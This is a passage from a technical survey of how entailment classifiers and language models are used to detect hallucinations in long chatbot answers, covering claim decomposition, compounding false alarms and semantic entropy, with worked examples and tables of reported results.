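The fine-tuned DeBERTa easily beat the prompted model, but Qwen3-8B is small and ran without its step-by-step reasoning mode, so a stronger model might have won. The last row suggests that general NLI training was of little use here until fine-tuning adapted it to the task. Even after fine-tuning, DeBERTa scored 0.75 on the claims held back for development, and most of its errors there came from confusing entailed claims with unverifiable ones. The competition's test claims were harder, because they came from cases where the first expert and a language model had disagreed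 about the label.

The result is consistent with the idea that NLI training gives a checker a useful start. But all the fine-tuned encoders had been trained on NLI first, including SciBERT, which did poorly. Galimzianova and colleagues did not fine-tune a DeBERTa without NLI training, so how much that training contributed is unknown.

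## Checking long responses claim by claim

A chatbot asked for a biography may write dozens of statements, some true and some false, with no source document to check them against. Claim decomposition rewrites such a response as short statements that a program can check one at a time. An entailment classifier does only one step of this process, and the other steps introduce errors that even a perfect classifier could not correct.

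### One biography in five steps

Suppose a chatbot writes this about a scientist (both the text and the person are invented):

> Elena Marsh is a marine biologist born in Dundee. She was the first woman to lead a winter survey of the Rockall Trough, and her team discovered a new species of coral. She left the Harbour Institute in 1998, when it was investigating missing money.

Only the birthplace is false, because Marsh comes from Perth. A typical checker works through five steps:

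1. **Split the response into claims.** A language model turns the three sentences into six claims but shortens "a winter survey" to "a survey". Another woman had already led a summer survey, so losing the qualifier makes a true statement false.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** The model replaces "she" with "Elena Marsh". A painter has the same name, and the claim about Dundee doesn't show which of them it concerns.
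3. **Find evidence.** A search on the birthplace returns a page about the painter, who does come from Dundee. A search on the coral returns nothing useful, because only an unpublished report mentions the discovery.
4. **Judge entailment.** The evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Assume that the classifier makes no mistakes here.
5. **Combine the verdicts.** The usual score is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

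| Claim | Original statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Marsh is a marine biologist | True | Supported |
| Elena Marsh was born in Dundee | False | Supported |
| Elena Marsh was the first woman to lead a survey of the Rockall Trough | True | Unsupported |
| Elena Marsh's team discovered a new species of coral | True | Unsupported |
| Elena Marsh left the Harbour Institute in 1998 | True | Supported |
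| The Harbour Institute was investigating missing money in 1998 | True | Supported |

The biography scores 4/6, or 67%, although five of its six statements are true. Three of the six verdicts are wrong, and the classifier caused none of these errors.

The last two verdicts are right, but the original sentence is still misleading. It suggests that Marsh was involved in the investigation, when in fact she left to become a professor and the investigation concerned somebody else. Checking the sentence's two claims separately cannot reveal this false impression, because both are true.

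### What splitting gains and loses

A sentence often contains too many claims for a single yes-or-no verdict. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people use Wikipedia to check biographies written by three AI systems. The biographies averaged 111 to 155 words but contained 26 to 41 separate facts. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Short claims are also easier for a classifier to judge. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used sentences from Wikipedia as claims and the web pages they cite as evidence. GPT-3.5 split each claim into subclaims, three on average. The claim's score was the harmonic mean of its subclaims' scores, a kind of average that one low score pulls down sharply. For T5-Large trained on ANLI, splitting raised the ROC AUC from 0.792 to 0.833, and from 0.802 to 0.872 on the longest claims in VitaminC. A T5 with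 3 billion parameters generally gained less, and its score fell slightly on a set of long paraphrases.

GPT-3.5 made few mistakes in splitting. Crowd workers checked 700 claims and found missing or distorted information in 8.6% of them. But at that rate, if errors are independent, a response with ten claims has a 59% chance of at least one error.

Some statements cannot be split into smaller claims because no shorter piece expresses what the whole statement says. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements.

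*FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy et al., 2025) describes a sentence in which President Barack Obama declares that the US will not send troops to Ukraine. The retrieved article attributes a similar statement to Joe Biden. If the splitter separates the speaker from the statement, the checker can no longer detect the error. Rawte and colleagues therefore judge the whole sentence and mark the wrong words. They argue that models trained on SNLI and MNLI miss such errors, but their diagram shows one of these models giving the neutral label a probability of 0.99. A detector that counts neutral as unsupported would have flagged the sentence.

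Splitting a response too finely can also distort its score. SAFE, an earlier checker that Song and colleagues examined, split one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, ranging from the first, that it is a place, to the last, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If only the last claim were unsupported, the remark would still score 75%.

Song and colleagues also found that FActScore's splitting prompt leaves pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game." Their checker, VeriScore, gives the language model each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that the model can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore also skips opinions, advice and fiction, which nobody can verify. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

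Even a full name may not be enough. When Min and colleagues requested a biography of John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes instead. Their annotators marked those facts as irrelevant, a verdict with no equivalent among the entailment labels. A checker that searched the whole web might have accepted all of those facts.

### When the search misses the evidence

Min and colleagues also built an automatic version of their test, in which a language model judges each fact against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They examined 30 of the wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave in this role:

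| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages had no direct evidence | 70% |
| Other passages distracted the model | 17% |
| The claim depended on missing context | 7% |
| The model was wrong despite having the right passage | 3% |
| The human label was wrong | 3% |

A perfect entailment classifier would have prevented only the second and fourth kinds of error, about a fifth of the total. The sample is small, but the gap between the first row and the others is large. Better search would not solve every case either. For example, a checker may need an actor's whole page to establish that the actor did not appear in a film, because the evidence is the film's absence from that page.

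Missing evidence is also the main reason people don't mark a claim as supported. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims against up to ten Google results each. The annotators found 55% of the claims supported and 3% contradicted. The other 42% were inconclusive, usually because no result covered some part of the claim. If a checker labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", as VeriScore does, about 94% of the claims with that label are inconclusive.

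Some claims that Wikipedia does not support will still be true. Min and colleagues took 30 such claims about little-known people, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three. A score based on Wikipedia alone therefore slightly understates how much of a response is true.

### Which models judge the claims

Systems that check long responses usually prompt a large language model to judge entailment. FActScore's prompt contains the retrieved passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?" VeriScore compared four language models with human annotators and chose GPT-4o, which agreed best with the annotators. It then used GPT-4o's verdicts to train a cheaper open model. Neither study tested an MNLI classifier.

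Later work uses the same approach. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is designed to be a faster version of VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

People agree fairly well on these judgements. In Min and colleagues' study, two annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of facts, depending on which system had written the biography. About 70% of their disagreements concerned debatable points, such as whether Gerhard Fischer, who is famous for the metal detector but only brought it to market, counts as an inventor. For VeriScore, all three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they all judged.

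ChatGPT's agreement with the annotators varied much more. Its F1 for finding unsupported facts was 87.5 on biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, 80.2 on ChatGPT's own biographies, and 65.8 on those by PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. The annotators found fewer unsupported facts in each successive set, and F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer.

Of these studies, only WiCE reports a direct result for a classifier trained on MNLI alone. Its evidence pages average about 120 sentences, so the classifiers scored each page in pieces and kept the highest entailment score. The table shows accuracy at deciding whether the evidence fully supports a subclaim.

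| Classifier | Training data | Premise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "supported" | | | 55.8% |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | Sentence | 57.9% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | Sentence | 66.8% |
| ALBERT | VitaminC | Sentence | 67.8% |
| ALBERT | MNLI and VitaminC | Sentence | 73.0% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | ANLI | Sentence | 71.8% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | ANLI | Up to 256 tokens | 79.6% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | ANLI and WiCE | Up to 256 tokens | 85.0% |
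| People | | Whole page | 94.4% |

The MNLI classifier did barely better than accepting every subclaim would have, and it apparently accepted nearly all of them. Its F1 was 71.9 and its accuracy was 57.9%. If both figures come from the same threshold, it accepted about 97% of the supported subclaims and 91% of the others. With 120 sentences per page, a 2% chance of a false match per sentence would be enough to produce that many wrong acceptances.

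The result may make MNLI look worse than it is. The same classifier was only 35.8% accurate on whole claims, where rejecting every claim would have been 67% accurate, so the threshold was clearly too lenient. Kamoi and colleagues had also used another RoBERTa model to remove easy examples, which probably left cases that are hard for similar models. But that doesn't explain why the RoBERTa model trained on SNLI did nine points better.

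In the two ALBERT rows, adding MNLI to VitaminC raised accuracy by five points. This is one of the few comparisons that show what MNLI contributes to a training mixture, and it suggests that MNLI can be useful even if it is not enough by itself.

When Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the right evidence sentences for 100 subclaims, it scored 92.0%, compared with 89.0% for the T5 trained on ANLI and WiCE. On 100 whole claims, however, GPT-4 scored 77.0% and T5 scored 88.0%, so even a strong language model may benefit from having claims split.

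### How false alarms add up

Longer responses require more verdicts, and each verdict can be wrong. This is also why taking the minimum score penalised longer summaries. The problem is separate from the false matches in long sources described earlier. Most tests concern long sources, but the effect of a long response is easy to calculate.

If the checker accepts each of $n$ supported claims with independent probability $a$, and one rejection is enough to flag the response, the chance that it passes is

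$$P(\text{pass}) = a^n$$

With 40 claims and $a = 0.95$, a completely correct response passes with probability $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, so the checker would flag about 87% of such responses. PerplexityAI's biographies averaged 41 claims, so 40 is not extreme.

A more lenient threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The table applies the normal-curve model introduced earlier for sentence pairs to a checker whose balanced accuracy on single claims is 75% at its best threshold.

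| Supported claims accepted | Correct 40-claim responses that pass | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.001% | 75% |
| 95% | 13% | 38% |
| 99% | 67% | 16% |
| 99.7% | 89% | 8% |

No row describes a useful checker of whole responses. In the second row, the checker would flag 92% of responses with one unsupported claim among 40, hardly more than the 87% of fully correct responses it would flag. In practice, a checker's errors tend to cluster. If it misjudges one claim about a person, it may misjudge several, and then more correct responses pass than the formula predicts. A threshold chosen on single sentences will still be too strict for long responses that must pass every check.

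Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) provide an extreme example in *HalluMix*. They tested seven detectors, one of them from their own company, on 6,500 examples converted from existing datasets. MiniCheck-7B judges a response one sentence at a time, and the whole response fails if any sentence does. Its accuracy was 84.7% on short examples from MNLI but 50.9% on summaries of government reports. It caught nearly all the hallucinated summaries, so if half of the summaries were faithful, it accepted only about 2% of those.

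Other features of HalluMix probably contributed to this result. Emery and colleagues cut the sources into chunks, shuffled them, and added ten irrelevant chunks to each faithful example but none to the hallucinated ones. The hallucinated summaries were summaries of different documents. Two detectors that processed the whole text scored over 91% on the government reports, but they could have done so by detecting the wrong topic. Their scores do not show that they could find one false date in a long summary.

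HalluMix includes no classifier trained on MNLI alone, so its evidence about MNLI is indirect. It would also be a poor test of such a classifier, because some of its examples come from MNLI, SNLI and all-nli, a collection that combines the two. A classifier trained on these datasets may already have trained on the same pairs, unless the examples came from the parts reserved for testing. Emery and colleagues warn that high scores on well-known sources could reflect this kind of exposure.

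*LongNovel* (2026) gives clearer evidence that wrong verdicts accumulate, because it compares two ways of using the same model. The benchmark contains summaries of about 900 to 1,500 words, based on passages from novels. In the first method, the model judges the whole summary at once. In the second, a program cuts the summary into 75-character segments and finds a relevant part of the novel for each. The summary passes only if every segment does, so even a summary of 1,200 characters needs 16 favourable verdicts.

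On passages of about 64,000 tokens, the second method lowered DeepSeek-v3's balanced accuracy from 68.0% to 51.0%. GPT-5.2's rose from 81.0% to 83.0%, which could easily be chance with 100 summaries. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-v3 made more mistakes on individual segments and these accumulated. This fits the formula, where a small difference in $a$ grows large over many claims. With 16 segments, a model that accepts 99% of supported segments passes 85% of correct summaries, while one that accepts 95% passes 44%.

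A low rate of flags is therefore important in practice. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) describes a Microsoft system that combines three detectors. One is a DeBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets and on longer documents, some of them labelled by GPT-4. The full system flagged only 25 of 630 test points from bulleted summaries, and a person confirmed 15 of them. False alarms thus affected fewer than 2% of the points but made up 40% of the flags. The figures do not show how many errors the system missed. On another internal test, the DeBERTa model alone found 59% of the hallucinations, and 54% of its flags were correct.

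### Reporting the share of supported claims

A checker can avoid failing almost every long response by reporting the share of each response's claims that have support. If every claim is correct and the checker accepts 95% of correct claims, a 40-claim response will usually score within seven points of 95%. FActScore averages this share over many responses.

The share has a bias of its own. If a fraction $s$ of the claims is really supported, and the checker accepts a fraction $a$ of supported claims and catches a fraction $c$ of unsupported ones, the expected score is

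$$\text{reported share} = s\,a + (1-s)(1-c)$$

A response that is 80% supported scores about 88% with the values in the second row of the table above ($a = 0.95$, $c = 0.38$) and 65% with those in the first row ($a = c = 0.75$). Two checkers can therefore give the same text very different scores, and a fixed pass mark such as 90% means something different for each.

The estimated share of supported facts can also be accurate when the individual verdicts are poor, because false alarms and missed errors cancel out. Such an estimate is good enough for ranking chatbots, but it can't show a reader which sentences to distrust. In Min and colleagues' study, InstructGPT's true score was 42.5%. Tossing a coin for each fact would give 50.0%, an error of 7.5 points. A small Llama model with retrieved passages estimated 56.6%, an error of 14.1 points, although it was much better than a coin at identifying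 unsupported facts. ChatGPT gave the most accurate individual verdicts, but its estimate was 5.1 points too high because most of its errors were accepting unsupported facts.

The share also weights all claims equally, so an invented criminal conviction counts no more than a wrong middle name. A system can also score higher by saying less. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests for biographies, and FActScore leaves those out. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the score together with how often a system declines and how many facts it gives.

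VeriScore includes length in the score itself. If a response has $|C|$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, and a typical response in that field contains $K$ claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose $K$ is 20. A cautious response with ten claims, all supported, has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, so it scores 0.67. A fuller response with 18 supported claims out of 24 scores 0.82, even though six of its claims are unsupported. The fuller response may be more helpful overall, but the score does not measure how safe it is to believe.

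### Checking against long or scattered sources

None of the tests in this part includes a classifier identified as trained on MNLI alone, so they give only indirect evidence of how one would perform. They do show that classifiers with more suitable training, and even large language models, have trouble with long sources.

In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) used book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens and summaries averaging 505. In about half of the summaries, GPT-4o added an invented sentence or rewrote one to contradict the original. They then trained a model that splits both texts into chunks, processes each chunk separately and learns which ones matter. They compared it with GPT-4o-mini, used on its own and within RefChecker, which extracts claims from the summary and checks each against the chapter.

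| Detector | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 50.1% | 60.0% | |
| RefChecker, claim by claim | 52.1% | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole summary | 53.1% | 78.7% | 57.4% |
| Trained chunk model | 54.5% | 73.2% | 67.2% |

AlignScore did no better than chance, since 50.1% of the summaries it flagged contained an error, compared with 52% of all test summaries. Checking claim by claim also did no better than giving GPT-4o-mini the whole summary. The trained model's lead is less certain than it appears, because with 52% of summaries altered, its precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 53%, not 67.2%. It had also trained on the same kinds of inserted errors that the test contains.

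LongNovel uses longer sources, of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its errors come partly from summaries written by language models and partly from deliberate changes to human-written summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on LongNovel | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
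| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

MiniCheck-7B is useless here, although it is among the better systems on LLM-AggreFact. A score well below 50% may partly reflect unusable outputs, which LongNovel counts as wrong answers. One Llama model scored zero at 64,000 tokens because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of checking the old one. The strongest models' scores hardly decline as sources get longer. Training on LongNovel brought a small model close to GPT-5.2, much as suitable training data helped checkers of short summaries.

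Source information can also be spread across several passages. RAGTruth contains 17,790 language model responses to 2,965 tasks, each of which involves answering a question from retrieved passages, describing structured data, or summarising. Yang and Huang used it to test several existing detectors and their own method, which groups related passages before judging entailment. The table gives F1 scores for finding responses that contain a hallucination. The first row can be calculated from the results of detectors that flagged all or nearly all of the responses.

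| Detector | Questions | Data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 30 | 78 | 37 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 31.9 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
| HHEM on separate claims | 28.1 | 76.0 | 31.2 |
| AlignScore, larger version | 36.2 | 61.6 | 29.6 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 30.7 | 73.3 | 46.1 |
| TrueTeacher | 32.0 | 64.9 | 40.1 |
| HHEM on grouped passages | 85.8 | 41.0 | 73.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 |

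Most existing detectors score close to the first row or below it, so an F1 of 78 on the data task is not impressive. The third row is RAGAS Faithfulness, which splits the response with a language model and judges the pieces with HHEM. Splitting made the results worse on all three tasks. It had helped in WiCE, but WiCE split single sentences and combined the scores of the pieces with a harmonic mean.

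Grouping the passages helped greatly with questions and summaries but made results worse on structured data. The paper reports an overall F1 of 72.2 for this method. That figure is hard to reconcile with the scores for the individual tasks, because most of the hallucinations are in the structured data task, where the method found only 42% of them.

Yang and Huang's questions that require facts from two documents come closest to a test of MNLI training. The small classifiers that scored near chance on these questions included nli-roberta-base, but Yang and Huang do not state what data it was trained on, so the result cannot be attributed to MNLI.

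### Finding invented names and dates in long answers

Claim decomposition is slow because one sentence can produce many claims, and each may need several searches. It also loses track of the original wording, so a flagged claim does not point to particular words in the response. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by checking entities such as names, dates and citations while the chatbot is still writing.

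Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal activations and outputs a probability for each token. To train it, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label the entities in thousands of long answers as supported or not. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the error in a phrase such as "born in 2002" may lie entirely in the last digits, and averaging over the phrase would lower the score.

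Obeso and colleagues tested three methods on long answers by Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. A simple probe had a ROC AUC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted some of the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, reached 0.71. The researchers did not run an MNLI classifier to verify the entities, so their results don't directly measure how well one would do this.

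Claude's labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate check using Wikipedia passages with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At that rate, an answer with 20 correct entities would have about three entities wrongly flagged. The probe's scores partly measure how well it reproduces Claude's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

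Checking entities also covers less than checking claims. In the biography of Elena Marsh, a probe might flag "Dundee" but miss the problem with the sentence about her departure, which connects correct names and dates in a misleading way.

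## Comparing sampled answers when there is no source text

Most of the checks described so far compare a statement with a document. When there is no document, a program can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. A model that has learned a fact should repeat it, though perhaps in different words, while details it makes up tend to vary. Two well-known methods use MNLI classifiers to compare the answers.

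### One sentence against twenty other passages

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) use extra samples in place of a source. They tried several ways of comparing the texts, and the NLI version works as follows:

1. The model writes the passage to be checked. It then writes 20 more from the same prompt at a higher temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random.
2. A large DeBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI takes one of the 20 samples as the premise and one sentence of the original passage as the hypothesis.
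3. The method drops the neutral label and rescales the other two probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. The sentence's score is its average contradiction probability over the 20 samples. A passage's score is the average over its sentences.

If $z_e$ and $z_c$ are the classifier's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, the score of sentence $r_i$ against samples $S^1, \dots, S^N$ is

$$\text{score}(r_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

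Dropping the neutral label can inflate the contradiction score for an irrelevant sample. Suppose a sample never mentions the subject of the sentence, and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.01 for entailment, 0.97 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. The rescaled score is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67, which looks like fairly strong evidence of an error even though entailment and contradiction together received only 0.03 of the probability.

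Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found 27.0% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33.1% partly wrong and 39.9% wholly wrong. The first two columns of figures below give the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when a detector finds more errors with fewer false alarms. A random detector's score equals the share of errors in the data. The "wholly wrong" column leaves out entirely invented passages. The last column gives the correlation with human scores for whole passages.

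| Method | Compared with | Any error | Wholly wrong | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | 73.0 | 29.7 | |
| GPT-3's average token probability | | 83.2 | 38.9 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | Samples | 82.0 | 46.0 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | Samples | 92.5 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
| Prompted language model | Samples | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | Wikipedia paragraph | 91.2 | 48.1 | 0.79 |
| Prompted language model | Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 65.3 | 0.86 |

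The MNLI classifier was almost as good as the prompted model at finding sentences with any error. It also needed much less computation, which matters because checking 1,908 sentences against 20 samples each takes 38,160 comparisons. It was no better than BERTScore at identifying sentences that were entirely wrong, possibly because a sentence with one wrong date contradicts a sample just as definitely as a sentence in which everything is wrong.

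In the last two rows, the opening paragraph of the real article replaces the samples. The gain was small for DeBERTa, so 20 samples were nearly as useful as that paragraph. The prompted model improved more.

### Grouping answers by meaning

SelfCheckGPT scores a particular sentence. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, instead measures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning:

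1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten.
2. The first answer starts a group. A classifier compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, in both directions. If each answer entails the other, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.
3. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in it.
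4. The score is the entropy of these group probabilities. It is zero if all the answers have the same meaning and rises as they spread over more groups.

For groups $c$ with probabilities $p(c)$, the entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Two-way entailment serves as a test of same meaning, since a specific answer can entail a vaguer one but not the reverse.

Many commercial models do not output the probabilities of their answers. For these models, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a discrete version of semantic entropy, in which $p(c)$ is the share of sampled answers in group $c$.

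Suppose five answers to the question of where the invented biologist Elena Marsh was born are "Perth", "She was born in Perth", "Perth, Scotland", "Dundee" and "In Dundee". The correct grouping is three and two, so the discrete entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.) A strict classifier may well split off "Perth, Scotland", because "Perth" alone could mean the city in Australia. The groups then have two, one and two members, and the entropy rises to

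$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 1.05 \text{ nats}$$

The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the classifier. If the classifier made the opposite mistake and merged Perth with Dundee, the entropy would be zero even though the answers disagree.

Small samples also tend to make the entropy estimate too low. If a model outputs Perth 60% of the time and Dundee 40% of the time, the true entropy is 0.67, but estimates from five samples average 0.56, and all five samples agree about 9% of the time. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, used an estimate from 100 samples as the true value and confirmed that the discrete version tends to underestimate entropy with ten samples. They point out that wrongly split groups raise the estimate. The two errors may cancel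 on average, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel on any particular question.

### Why the classifier needs the question

Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of both answers before passing them to their classifier, a large DeBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI. They include the question because a bare name like "Paris" asserts nothing, and entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

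MNLI's pairs have no questions attached, so this input is unlike anything in the training data. The repeated question also makes any two answers share more words, which could mislead a classifier that relies on word overlap. The important difference between answers can be small. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

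The classifier nevertheless did well on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 of its decisions by hand for each of two question-answering datasets. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% of the time on CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a paragraph. At a very high temperature its accuracy fell to 61%, because many answers were nonsense and had no clear meaning to compare.

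Even 92.7% accuracy allows frequent grouping mistakes. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the last nine must each be matched to the first. With an independent 7.3% chance of missing each match, at least one answer would be put in the wrong group about half the time. One misplaced answer out of ten raises the discrete entropy from zero to 0.33.

The right grouping can also depend on how much detail the question requires. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put the two dates in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

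### Results on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could detect wrong answers from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The ordinary entropy in the table treats every wording as a different answer and adjusts for length. The figures are ROC AUC values for detecting wrong answers rather than unsupported text.

| Dataset | Ordinary entropy | Number of groups | Semantic entropy |
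|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CoQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Grouping by meaning improved the prediction by only two or three points. TriviaQA's reference answers are mostly single words or short phrases, so there are few ways to rephrase them.

The gain was larger when Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Farquhar and colleagues compared DeBERTa with several language models and chose GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, because it agreed well with human raters and led to good detection. These results therefore don't measure an MNLI classifier, though they are often cited for semantic entropy in general.

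### Long answers need shorter comparisons

Two long answers almost never entail each other as wholes, because each would have to contain everything in the other. If two biographies make ten claims each, and every claim has an independent 80% chance of appearing in the other biography, the chance that each entails the other is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. Ten such biographies would usually form ten groups with an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, whether or not they were accurate.

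Farquhar and colleagues found that regenerating one sentence at a time did not solve the problem. A model may write about a person's family in one sample and about their job in the next, which is a change of subject, not a disagreement. Their version for long answers splits the text into claims and then turns each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
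2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model gives three new, short answers to each question.
4. The method groups these answers together with the original claim and calculates their discrete entropy.
5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

DeBERTa, an MNLI classifier, groups the sampled answers by meaning. It gave better results than the language models on the examples used to design the method, and Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the claims and answers are short. They relaxed the test for same meaning because DeBERTa missed too many matches. Two answers now count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

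The relaxed rule would group "Perth, Scotland" with "Perth", and "1 October 1998" with "1998". It can also merge answers that disagree. If the first answer is "Scotland", "Perth" and "Dundee" both join its group, because each entails "Scotland" and the procedure compares new answers only with a group's first member. The entropy is then zero. If "Perth" comes first, "Dundee" gets its own group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order of comparison can affect the groups even with the strict rule, though they saw little sign of it in practice.

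The test used 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. Semantic entropy had a clearly higher ROC AUC than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or asking it whether the claim was true given the alternative answers. With only 45 false claims, the sampling error on a ROC AUC is about 0.09 either way. The main source of mistakes was the question-writing step, which often produced questions that missed the point of the claim, and a better entailment classifier would not correct that.

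*SeSE* (2025) reports a larger test, on 7,407 claims from long answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. About a quarter of the claims were false. Discrete semantic entropy reached a ROC AUC of 0.78 to 0.85, and the paper's own method, which maps how the claims and sampled responses are connected, reached 0.81 to 0.86. GPT-5-mini judged entailment for both methods. These scores are higher than the 0.71 that Obeso and colleagues reported for semantic entropy on long answers by Llama 3.3, but the models, claims and procedures all differed.

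### Replacing the MNLI classifier with a language model

*SeSE* also tested other entailment judges on some of its long answers. DeBERTa did poorly at deciding whether a long response supports a short claim, and GPT-5 did no better than the cheaper GPT-5-mini. DeBERTa's poor result is compatible with Farquhar and colleagues' success with it, because they compared only short texts. SelfCheckGPT's results are harder to reconcile, since its premises were whole passages, but those passages averaged only 185 tokens, and even there the prompted model did somewhat better.

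A stronger judge seems to make little difference on short answers. *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) applies semantic entropy to answers about images. Replacing a small DeBERTa with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the ROC AUC from 0.745 to 0.765 on one dataset and from 0.775 to 0.786 on another.

How a method uses the entailment scores can matter more than which model produces them. In *SeSE*'s tests on short answers, semantic entropy with GPT-5-mini as the judge averaged between 0.63 and 0.78 across the four models that wrote the answers. Kernel language entropy, which keeps degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into fixed groups, averaged between 0.69 and 0.81 with a DeBERTa trained on MNLI, and scored higher for all four models. Sorting answers into fixed groups turns a borderline entailment score into a yes or a no, which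 loses information that kernel language entropy keeps.

MNLI classifiers are still used for this task. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (November 2026) groups answers with a large DeBERTa model trained on MNLI. In some of its runs, the two answers being compared can total at most 100 tokens. That is plenty for names and dates, but it would cut off most of the text in paragraph-length answers.

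### Agreement on the answer and agreement on the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a detector more text to compare. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors use this reasoning or only the final answer. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and edited them in two ways. FORCE replaced every final answer with the correct one, and REMOVE deleted the steps that stated an answer. Neither edit changed the rest of the reasoning, and each solution kept its original label as right or wrong.

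Two of the detectors depend on entailment. One measures how rarely the solutions contradict one another, much like SelfCheckGPT, and the other is a rescaled semantic entropy. The researchers' own detector, TRACT, uses no entailment model and relies instead on features such as hedging words, the length of steps, and how much vocabulary the solutions share. The table gives ROC AUC averaged over five language models, with FORCE before the slash and REMOVE after it.

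| Problems | Non-contradiction | Semantic entropy | TRACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
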